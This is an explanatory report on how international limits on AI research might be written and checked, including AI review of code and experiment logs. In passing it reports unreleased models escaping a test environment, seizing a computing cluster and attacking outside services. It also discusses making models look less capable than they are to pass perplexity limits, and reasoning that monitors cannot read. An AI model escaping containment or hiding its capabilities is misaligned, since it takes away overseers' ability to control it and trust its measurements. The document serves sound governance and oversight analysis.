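# Checking bans on AI research by automated review of code and experiments

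## Why an agreement might restrict AI research itself

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) include research restrictions alongside limits on computer chips. A research restriction forbids or limits a kind of research, regardless of how much computing power the research uses. These restrictions target work that would make the most capable AI systems more capable, especially automated AI research and development (R&D), in which AI systems do much or all of the work of human researchers and engineers. A government that signed such an agreement would want evidence that the other signatories were complying. One way to get some is to have an AI system read AI laboratories' code and experiment records and report any sign of forbidden work.

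Proposals to restrict AI research grew out of a weakness in the plans to control chips alone. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than the ideas, code and measurements that make up research.

### Three inputs and a cap on one of them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, in which a program shows the model many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the model's output. The result depends on three inputs. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic used in training, usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, images and practice tasks with checkable answers. Algorithms are the methods, including the structure of the model and the rule for adjusting its numbers.

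Of these, compute is the easiest for an outsider to see, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A detailed draft treaty therefore starts with compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would prohibit any training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. By the paper's figures, existing models have already exceeded the cap, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

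Such a cap leaves algorithms free to improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for what follows:

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

The compute multiplier represents the quality of the algorithms. A method with a multiplier of 2 does with one chip what the older method did with two. Suppose an agreement caps training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and, for illustration only, the multiplier doubles every year. After three years, a training run at the cap would achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods in use when the agreement was signed. That is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B took to train, and it is possible without breaking the cap. Better data has much the same effect.

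*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that a durable halt would have to cover all three inputs, since progress in one can cancel a limit on another. Scher's second reason for restricting research is that some of it would undermine the chip controls. The standard example is research on decentralised training, which spreads one training job over many scattered sites and would weaken a monitoring system built around large ones.

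Testing a new algorithm takes chips, so a chip cap could slow algorithm research as well as limit computing power. The more a shortage of chips already holds that research back, the less a separate rule about research would add. Scher notes that the size of this bottleneck is not public knowledge and that earlier analyses disagree about it. Whatever its size, some useful experiments are small enough to escape any chip count.

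### How AI research is done and recorded

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the training program adjusted it differently. To test the idea, the researcher first edits a few dozen lines in the codebase, which contains all of the organisation's program code and the history of changes to it. The researcher saves the edit as a code change, and the codebase then holds the old lines, the new lines, who or what made the change, the time, and usually a short note on the purpose. Anyone with access can go back to the code as it was on any earlier day.

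The researcher then tests the new code in a run, which is one execution of a training job or experiment on computing hardware. The first runs are small. The researcher trains one miniature model with the new code and another with the old, then compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. Background software called an experiment tracker records each run's settings, code version, data and results, so a colleague can check months later which version of the code produced which results and repeat the run.

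If the small run goes well, researchers run a larger one, because a good result on a small model is weak evidence that an idea will work on a large one. Scher cites reports from practitioners that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and a finding that several of the most consequential algorithmic advances bring different benefits at small and large scale. Ideas that still work in the larger runs are used to train the company's next major model.

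Researchers keep these records for their own use, since they cannot build on an experiment if nobody remembers its settings. Reviewing code and experiments is conceivable as a form of verification because the records exist before any inspector asks for them.

AI systems now do a large part of the work just described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at that company, one of the leading laboratories. Until about 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves, and then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. In 2025 they started using coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, to write or edit whole files. Agents there can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress but a fair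 indication of how much a reviewer would have to read.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

The closest outside look at the question comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and training compute. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

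The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR found that the index had risen at 1.9 times its previous rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but called this substantially uncertain.

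For overall progress to double in speed, researchers' work must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. Progress in effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of algorithms and training compute. If the total doubles while training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times by Cotra's estimate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires speeding up labour four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas running out, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own gain at about twelve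 times.

These figures agree surprisingly well, but one depends on a chain of assumptions and the other is self-reported. By the same assumptions, anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up of research labour implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling, or that it happened at all.

Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence, because Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published evidence also has limits. Mowshowitz accepts the doubling in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), but grants that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

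Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which recent frontier models tried to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This early version of the test compared the models with only one human invention, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

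The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured how fast a company moves when people and AI systems work together, while Epoch AI's October test measured what the systems can invent alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So AI is very probably speeding up AI research at the leading laboratories, though by how much is disputed, and people still direct it. This may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added later in November that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

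### Who wants limits, and why

MIRI's draft goes furthest. Scher and colleagues believe developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, before someone builds superintelligence. They also fear a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build successors that are better at it, and so on, within months or a few years. They want to stop capabilities from advancing before that loop can start, for decades if necessary.

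In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request. They signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, especially through automated AI R&D. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. IFP finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would bring serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good answer. The letter contains no detailed argument for any of them. IFP judges that the first has empirical support and that the other two rest mostly on qualitative argument.

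IFP sees faster AI research as creating risk in two ways. It makes dangers arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences against, for example, an engineered virus. It may also leave people with less oversight of the systems doing the research. IFP cites an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

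Under IFP's conditional remedy, analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety research, defences, or wider use of existing AI. Research might still go much faster than it does today. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed Plan A, which includes openness about research.

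METR's findings have made some of these calls more urgent. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. However, METR's own *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of last July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

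### Objections to slowing research

The most obvious objection is that research that makes AI more capable may also bring new medicines and faster economic growth, and a restriction would make people wait for them. IFP takes this objection seriously, so it wants a threshold to be met before any limit applies. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and say their agreement would also give up the American lead in AI, burden industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

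Rivalry between countries strengthens the objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt must be global. A sceptic can use the same estimate to argue against starting a halt at all, because a country that complies loses badly if another cheats, and banned research is easier to hide than a banned data centre.

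A ban would also affect people who want to obey it. Scher expects that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. Supporters would see that reduction as the purpose of the law, but opponents will ask how many researchers in neighbouring, permitted fields would also stop work for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. IFP similarly warns against setting up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

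Other critics doubt the danger more than they doubt the proposed restrictions. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents lack creativity and judgment when a research question isn't clearly specified. It adds that even if agents improve, other bottlenecks may appear, such as limited compute and slow data collection from real-world experiments. IFP says full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Skill at problems with checkable answers may also not carry over to messier work. METR partly concedes this, since the doubling it reports applies to well-specified tasks and might not extend to others.

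These doubts seriously weaken the case for pacing, which rests entirely on a coming acceleration, but they weaken the argument from the chip cap much less. Algorithms were improving when people did all the research, and even that slower progress would eventually undermine a cap on training compute.

### From a restriction to an AI reviewer

No agreement restricting AI research is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic give some idea of what checking such an agreement would involve. The company invited METR in and decided what METR could publish. It said its redactions protected information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny recounts that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A verification body, which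 checks compliance on behalf of the parties to an agreement, could not work on those terms. It also could not easily hire enough experts to read everything that thousands of engineers and their agents write.

An AI reviewer is an AI system that reads an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports whether they show prohibited work. Scher includes it in a catalogue of 28 possible ways to verify research restrictions, along with whistleblowers, resident auditors and search warrants. The reviewer might pass on only its findings, for instance that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm, so that foreign inspectors never see the code itself. Software companies already use AI tools to review code, mainly for bugs and security flaws, but nobody has yet built one to enforce a treaty.

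## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

An AI reviewer compares records with a rule, so its findings can't be clearer than the rule. Work on the wording has hardly begun. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. Existing treaties and proposals define the forbidden work in five ways: by its subject or method, its purpose, who or what does it, its result, or the resources it uses. The choice determines what evidence a reviewer needs and how much judgment it must use.

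### Rules about subject or method

The most direct approach is to list what nobody may study. *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft treaty designates five kinds of work as restricted research:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient
- decentralised training methods, and training methods designed for consumer hardware
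- research into AI paradigms other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips or their components
- design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division within the treaty's agency would sort all this work into two classes, banned and controlled. Governments would have to outlaw and prevent banned research. Controlled research could continue only if the government monitored it and gave the division access to it. The article would also forbid countries to fund, host, teach or publish banned research, which would raise free-speech objections in some of them.

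Some of these categories suit code review well. Decentralised training, for example, needs code that splits one job among distant sites, shrinks the updates that the sites exchange, and keeps running when a site drops out. An experienced engineer would recognise such code quickly, and an AI reviewer probably would too.

The category that matters most, improvements to frontier methods, is much harder to check. "Would improve model capabilities" describes an effect, which a reviewer can't see in the code. Forty changed lines might make the next model better or worse, or make no difference, and the researcher who wrote them has to run an experiment to find out. Even a good result in a small run doesn't prove that the change would help a larger model. A reviewer would therefore have to predict how a change would affect a model that nobody has trained. The words "or use" widen the category to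 include work such as getting an existing chatbot to answer on fewer chips.

Drafters can avoid the prediction by naming a method to ban, such as reasoning in a form humans cannot read. Today's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which people or monitoring software can check for signs of trouble. Coconut, a design that Meta researchers published in 2024, instead keeps those steps as long lists of numbers and never turns them into words. A rule against such designs might forbid training any model that takes more than a stated number of reasoning steps without producing text.

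A reviewer would look for a breach in the code that produces the model's next input. An ordinary language model converts its final numbers into a word, then takes that word as part of its next input. A design like Coconut skips the word and feeds the numbers straight back in. This difference takes up little code, and a reviewer can find it without judging how capable the model is.

This rule would fail in borderline cases. Every language model does some unreadable computation between one word and the next, so the drafters must choose how much to allow, and a developer can get more of it just by adding layers. A developer could also train a model by rewarding only correct answers. The model's written steps may then drift into a shorthand that nobody can follow, even though the code looks the same as a compliant company's.

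Lists of methods also go out of date. A note published with *Article VIII* gives the example of AlphaGo, which was state of the art in 2016 but was not developed in stages that neatly match those used now. A rule written around today's stages could have missed it. The draft addresses this partly through its category of paradigms beyond machine learning, which is so broad that it might cover decades-old work on logic and planning.

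The other safeguard is a power to revise. Research Controls could interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers, change the definitions, and move work between the controlled and banned classes. Revision creates little difficulty for a reviewer, because code changes and definitions are both dated, and the reviewer can check each change against the definitions in force on the day it was made. Governments would find this power harder to accept, since they would ratify the treaty without knowing what it might forbid their laboratories to do three years later. However, the division's answers to researchers would build up a record of decided cases that would help with later borderline projects.

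### Rules about purpose

Negotiators faced a similar problem with chemical and biological weapons, because nearly everything that goes into them also has peaceful uses. They defined the weapons largely by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

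A ban defined by intended purpose covers more than any list of substances could. A new nerve agent comes under the ban immediately, even if no inspector has heard of it. A similar AI rule might forbid research intended to produce superintelligence, whatever architecture it uses.

To apply it, a reviewer would read project proposals, planning documents and the notes attached to code changes to learn what people meant to achieve. The weapons conventions also suggest a more objective test of whether the type and amount of work fit the declared purpose. A team whose declared project is reading medical scans should not be training a language model on ten thousand chips. An AI reviewer could make many such comparisons cheaply, and they do not depend on anyone's honesty about motives.

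Even so, purpose is a weaker guide in AI than in chemistry. Tonnes of nerve agent have almost no peaceful use, but a better training algorithm has many, and the same algorithm may improve both a medical model and a frontier model. Stated purposes are also easy to change. Leading laboratories now say openly that they want to build extremely capable systems, but a purpose-based ban would give them a strong reason to stop writing this down. Coding agents complicate matters further, because the note explaining a code change may come from the agent that wrote the code.

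The chemical convention relies on purpose but also lists named chemicals, with duties to declare them and limits on amounts. For chemicals on the most dangerous list, a country may hold no more than one tonne in total for permitted purposes, which gives inspectors a quantity to check. The biological convention has no comparable lists and no inspectorate. Both conventions prohibit acts from development onward and do not forbid research as such. A restriction on AI research would have to apply at an earlier stage, when purposes are less settled and there is less to count.

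### Rules about who does the work

A ban could limit the part that AI systems play in research, rather than the subject of the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. The law would have to set its limit somewhere between the two.

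One possible rule would forbid merging any AI-written change into the training code, or starting any AI-designed run, until a named person had approved it. The evidence would be easy to find, because codebases commonly record who approved a change and experiment trackers can record who launched a run.

Amodei's description of full RSI also mentions understanding, however, and a log can show that someone clicked a button to approve a change but not that they understood it. A reviewer could catch the worst cases, such as someone who approves 400 substantial changes in a four-hour afternoon. That is 36 seconds per change, too little time to read them properly. But someone who waits ten minutes before each click leaves a respectable record whether or not they read anything. Agents now write so much of the code that approval could easily become a formality.

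Amodei prefers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The company describes the wait as an experiment, and no outside body enforces it.

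Dated logs could show whether a company had kept to such a rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies keep a database of everything their chips do, recording the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the chip-hours. Suppose a company declares a new model finished on March 1 and promises not to use it for capabilities research until March 15. The reviewer selects every entry before March 15 in which someone used that model. Most come from the teams that test it for safety, but one from March 9 shows a group that designs training algorithms using it to write code for an experiment. This entry may show that the company broke its promise, so the reviewer asks the company to explain it.

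The reviewer needed only a start date, a log entry and a description of the user's work, and didn't have to judge whether the experiment was good or would make a later model more capable. Under a ban on research that "improves frontier capabilities", the same March 9 entry would not be enough to decide the case. Experts would have to read the algorithm and guess how it would behave at full scale, and they might disagree.

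The waiting rule still requires some judgment. Companies improve their models in many small steps, and someone must decide which steps produce a "new" model and restart the waiting period. The rule also needs a definition of capabilities research, because a new model might repair a data-loading program that both safety and capabilities teams use. Drafters could remove much of this doubt by forbidding all internal use during the wait, apart from a short list of tests. That version would be easier to check but more burdensome for the company.

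The delay would be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates it with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement (which Lifland calls a generous assumption), would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland wants a longer wait but thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. A rule of this kind also would not restrict research by people.

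### Rules about results

A results-based rule lets developers do any research they like as long as their models stay below an agreed level of ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, argues for limits of this kind. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist had proposed a measure of ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

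Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A tester then takes text that the model has never seen and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

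Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call "pretraining loss", is (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 2) / 3, or about 0.92. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

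*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short news summary from overfeed.news, gives OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula above does, perplexity falls from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2 in that range.

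In Pachocki's scheme, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The basic check is simple. A tester runs the model on an agreed text and records its perplexity. A perplexity limit would also cover gains from more efficient methods, which a compute cap misses. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but calls it much better than compute alone, because such methods appear to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

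A perplexity limit would give developers an incentive to make their best models look worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example. A model that never produces the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and a single such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick. To catch subtler ones, they would need to review the pretraining code and data, even though the rule limits only results, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden.

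Changes made in good faith could also distort the measure. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or split text into tokens in a new way. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average per token rises even if the model is just as capable. Measuring per character would fix that problem, but Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can define gaming precisely in general.

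A more basic objection to using perplexity is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. A good deal of a model's usefulness comes from that stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives this as one of three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve there and offered to work on shared measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal losses. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

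According to Lorica's account of Anthropic's argument, a limit on loss alone would lead laboratories to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap had pushed all effort into the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become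 superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case a cap might come too late to prevent the feedback loop that its supporters fear.

A results rule also lets researchers accumulate unused pretraining improvements during the limit, and rivals might steal them. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, a company could use these improvements to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because delay has value and negotiators can amend a flawed standard. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic progress in pretraining. But that addition would bring back the difficulty in *Article VIII*, because someone would have to decide which research counts as progress.

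### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Laboratories have also written limits for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will handle severe risks, and its April 2025 version had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model would reach the lower one, "High", if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It would reach "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept that up for several months. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

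A critic can fairly say that these words are too vague to bind anyone. OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, which tasks a superhuman scientist must do, and how to estimate the help that its staff get. Even the fivefold test depends on a kind of measurement that is still very rough. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, reasonable analyses of the speed-up differed by more than a factor of two. That uncertainty matters little when the true figure is two and the threshold is five, but near the threshold it would let a company choose its answer. The test also comes late, because at five times the 2024 pace, a company would make what was fifteen months of progress in 2024 in the three months before it had to stop.

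OpenAI's newer principles have met the same complaint. One calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the OpenAI article, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The principles as quoted there contain no number, and developers could satisfy "evolving" by raising the limit whenever they approach it.

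The perplexity proposal is a partial reply, because it offers a quantity that outsiders could test. Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. Vague thresholds also have a more general defence. Lifland sees no way at present to avoid contested judgment calls about blocking a model, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have governments make those calls than companies. That defence works only if someone other than the developer applies the threshold, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post does not name anyone to do so.

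### Rules about resources

The last approach limits the resources research can use. MIRI's draft sets thresholds for training runs and would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An inspector can check the chip limit by finding and counting chips.

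The draft would still allow a lot of research. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At half that speed, sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. A small group could therefore run two-week experiments all year without breaking either limit.

In a blog version of the compute reallocation proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a different resource rule for large companies, which would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities R&D, for example at 15%. In their illustration, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% for serving customers. After reallocation, capabilities research gets 19%, customers get 51%, and safety research also gets more. Companies would regularly publish accounts of their compute, and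 independent auditors would verify them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

Under a cap on chip-hours for capabilities research, a reviewer would add up the hours and check that jobs were labelled correctly. The addition is easy, but deciding whether a job is capabilities research takes judgment. One wrong label in a thousand would barely change the total, whereas under an outright ban, a single mislabelled project could be the violation that matters.

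Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating would defeat their basic disclosure method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap could report 15% while using 21%, which is 40% more than it is allowed. A percentage cap would also let a company that doubles its stock of chips double its capabilities research, unless the rule sets an absolute limit too.

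A verified account of how a company uses its compute would support the other rules too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research need such an account, including limits that don't mention compute. A company could keep a perfect 14-day record on its monitored chips while using the new model on unmonitored ones. The March 9 log entry is useful only if the log covers every chip that could have run the model.

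An agreement could combine several kinds of rule, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad definition with lists and quantities. Waiting periods and compute shares could cover most routine work, while broader bans on methods or purposes would apply to fewer cases and get more human attention. The table rates each kind of rule separately, assuming the reviewer has complete records.

| Kind of rule | Clarity | Coverage | Ease of evasion |
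|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or method, as in *Article VIII* | Medium for a named method; low for "would improve model capabilities" | Wide, but lists of methods go out of date | Moderate: developers can switch to an unlisted method |
| Purpose, as in the weapons conventions | Low, except where the scale of the work contradicts the declared purpose | Very wide, including methods not yet invented | Easy: people can stop writing down their aims |
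| Who does the work, as in the 14-day wait | High for dates; medium for what counts as a new model; low for meaningful human approval | Narrow: research by people continues | Moderate: approvals can become a formality, and small model updates may not restart the clock |
| Result, as in the perplexity limit | High once all parties share a test | Medium: it misses gains from reinforcement learning and unused discoveries | Moderate: a developer can make a model look worse than it is |
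| Resources, as in a 15% cap on compute for capabilities R&D | High for totals; medium for labels | Medium: it misses small experiments and gains in efficiency | Hard on a large scale; easier for small amounts |

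## What must be declared, recorded and opened to review

The ratings in that table are for a reviewer with complete records. A company has little reason to supply them unless an agreement settles who must keep records, what the records must contain, and how much of them outsiders may see.

### Who would have to declare

Scher proposes that organisations and individuals declare themselves to the verification body if they pose a significant risk of doing banned research. They could pose that risk because their permitted work resembles banned research or because they have the skills and equipment to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves even if they gave up frontier research and only ran their existing models for customers.

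Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. The count falls to thousands if it includes only the technical staff of frontier companies, and rises to tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. A register of tens of millions would mean monitoring a whole profession, but a verification body could plausibly keep a register of tens of thousands.

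A register of people also covers less of the research as AI agents take over more of it. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. A useful declaration would probably have to list the agents an organisation uses for research as well as its staff.

Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, available on the If Anyone Builds It website, would have each country's own agency stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. The agency would explain to them what the treaty restricts and run a secure channel for reporting banned discoveries made by accident. The article also suggests tracking the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, which would place a much heavier burden on people who may have broken no rule.

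Governments already declare some research to international inspectors. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a government must describe the research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls and say where it takes place, even if the work involves no nuclear material. A declaration form from Myanmar's atomic energy department (DAE Myanmar, 2018) lists seven kinds of such research: conversion of nuclear material, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (low-power test assemblies), reprocessing, and the processing of certain radioactive waste.

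Under the Additional Protocol, a government must file its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and an update by May 15 every year, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). A government with nothing new to report must still declare that nothing has changed. An AI agreement could usefully copy that last duty, because a government that hid a change by reporting nothing new would be making a false statement.

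The protocol's other requirements would need to be stricter for AI. A laboratory can begin and finish an AI research project in weeks, so a yearly update would miss most projects. Most frontier AI research is also private, and the protocol is weaker on private research. Governments promise only to make reasonable efforts to report it, and only in the most sensitive fields. A general description and an address may be enough to send an inspector to an enrichment laboratory, but they reveal almost nothing about a training algorithm.

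### What each record shows

A declared organisation would therefore have to keep detailed records and make them available. The six kinds of record in the table exist in some form at most large AI laboratories.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code history | Every changed line, with its author, date and usually a note | Whether anyone ran the code, at what scale, and with what result |
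| Experiment tracker entries | Settings, code version, data and results of each run | Runs that nobody connected to the tracker |
| Job-scheduler logs (the scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips) | Who used how many chips, and when | What the job computed, since users choose the job's name |
| Data manifests (lists of the files used in training) | The source, type and amount of data | Whether a clever choice of data made the model better |
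| Research documents | Aims, plans, and reasons for dropping or continuing a project | Anything people settled in conversation |
| Transcripts of AI research agents | Instructions, commands, and much of the written reasoning | Computation that the model never puts into words |

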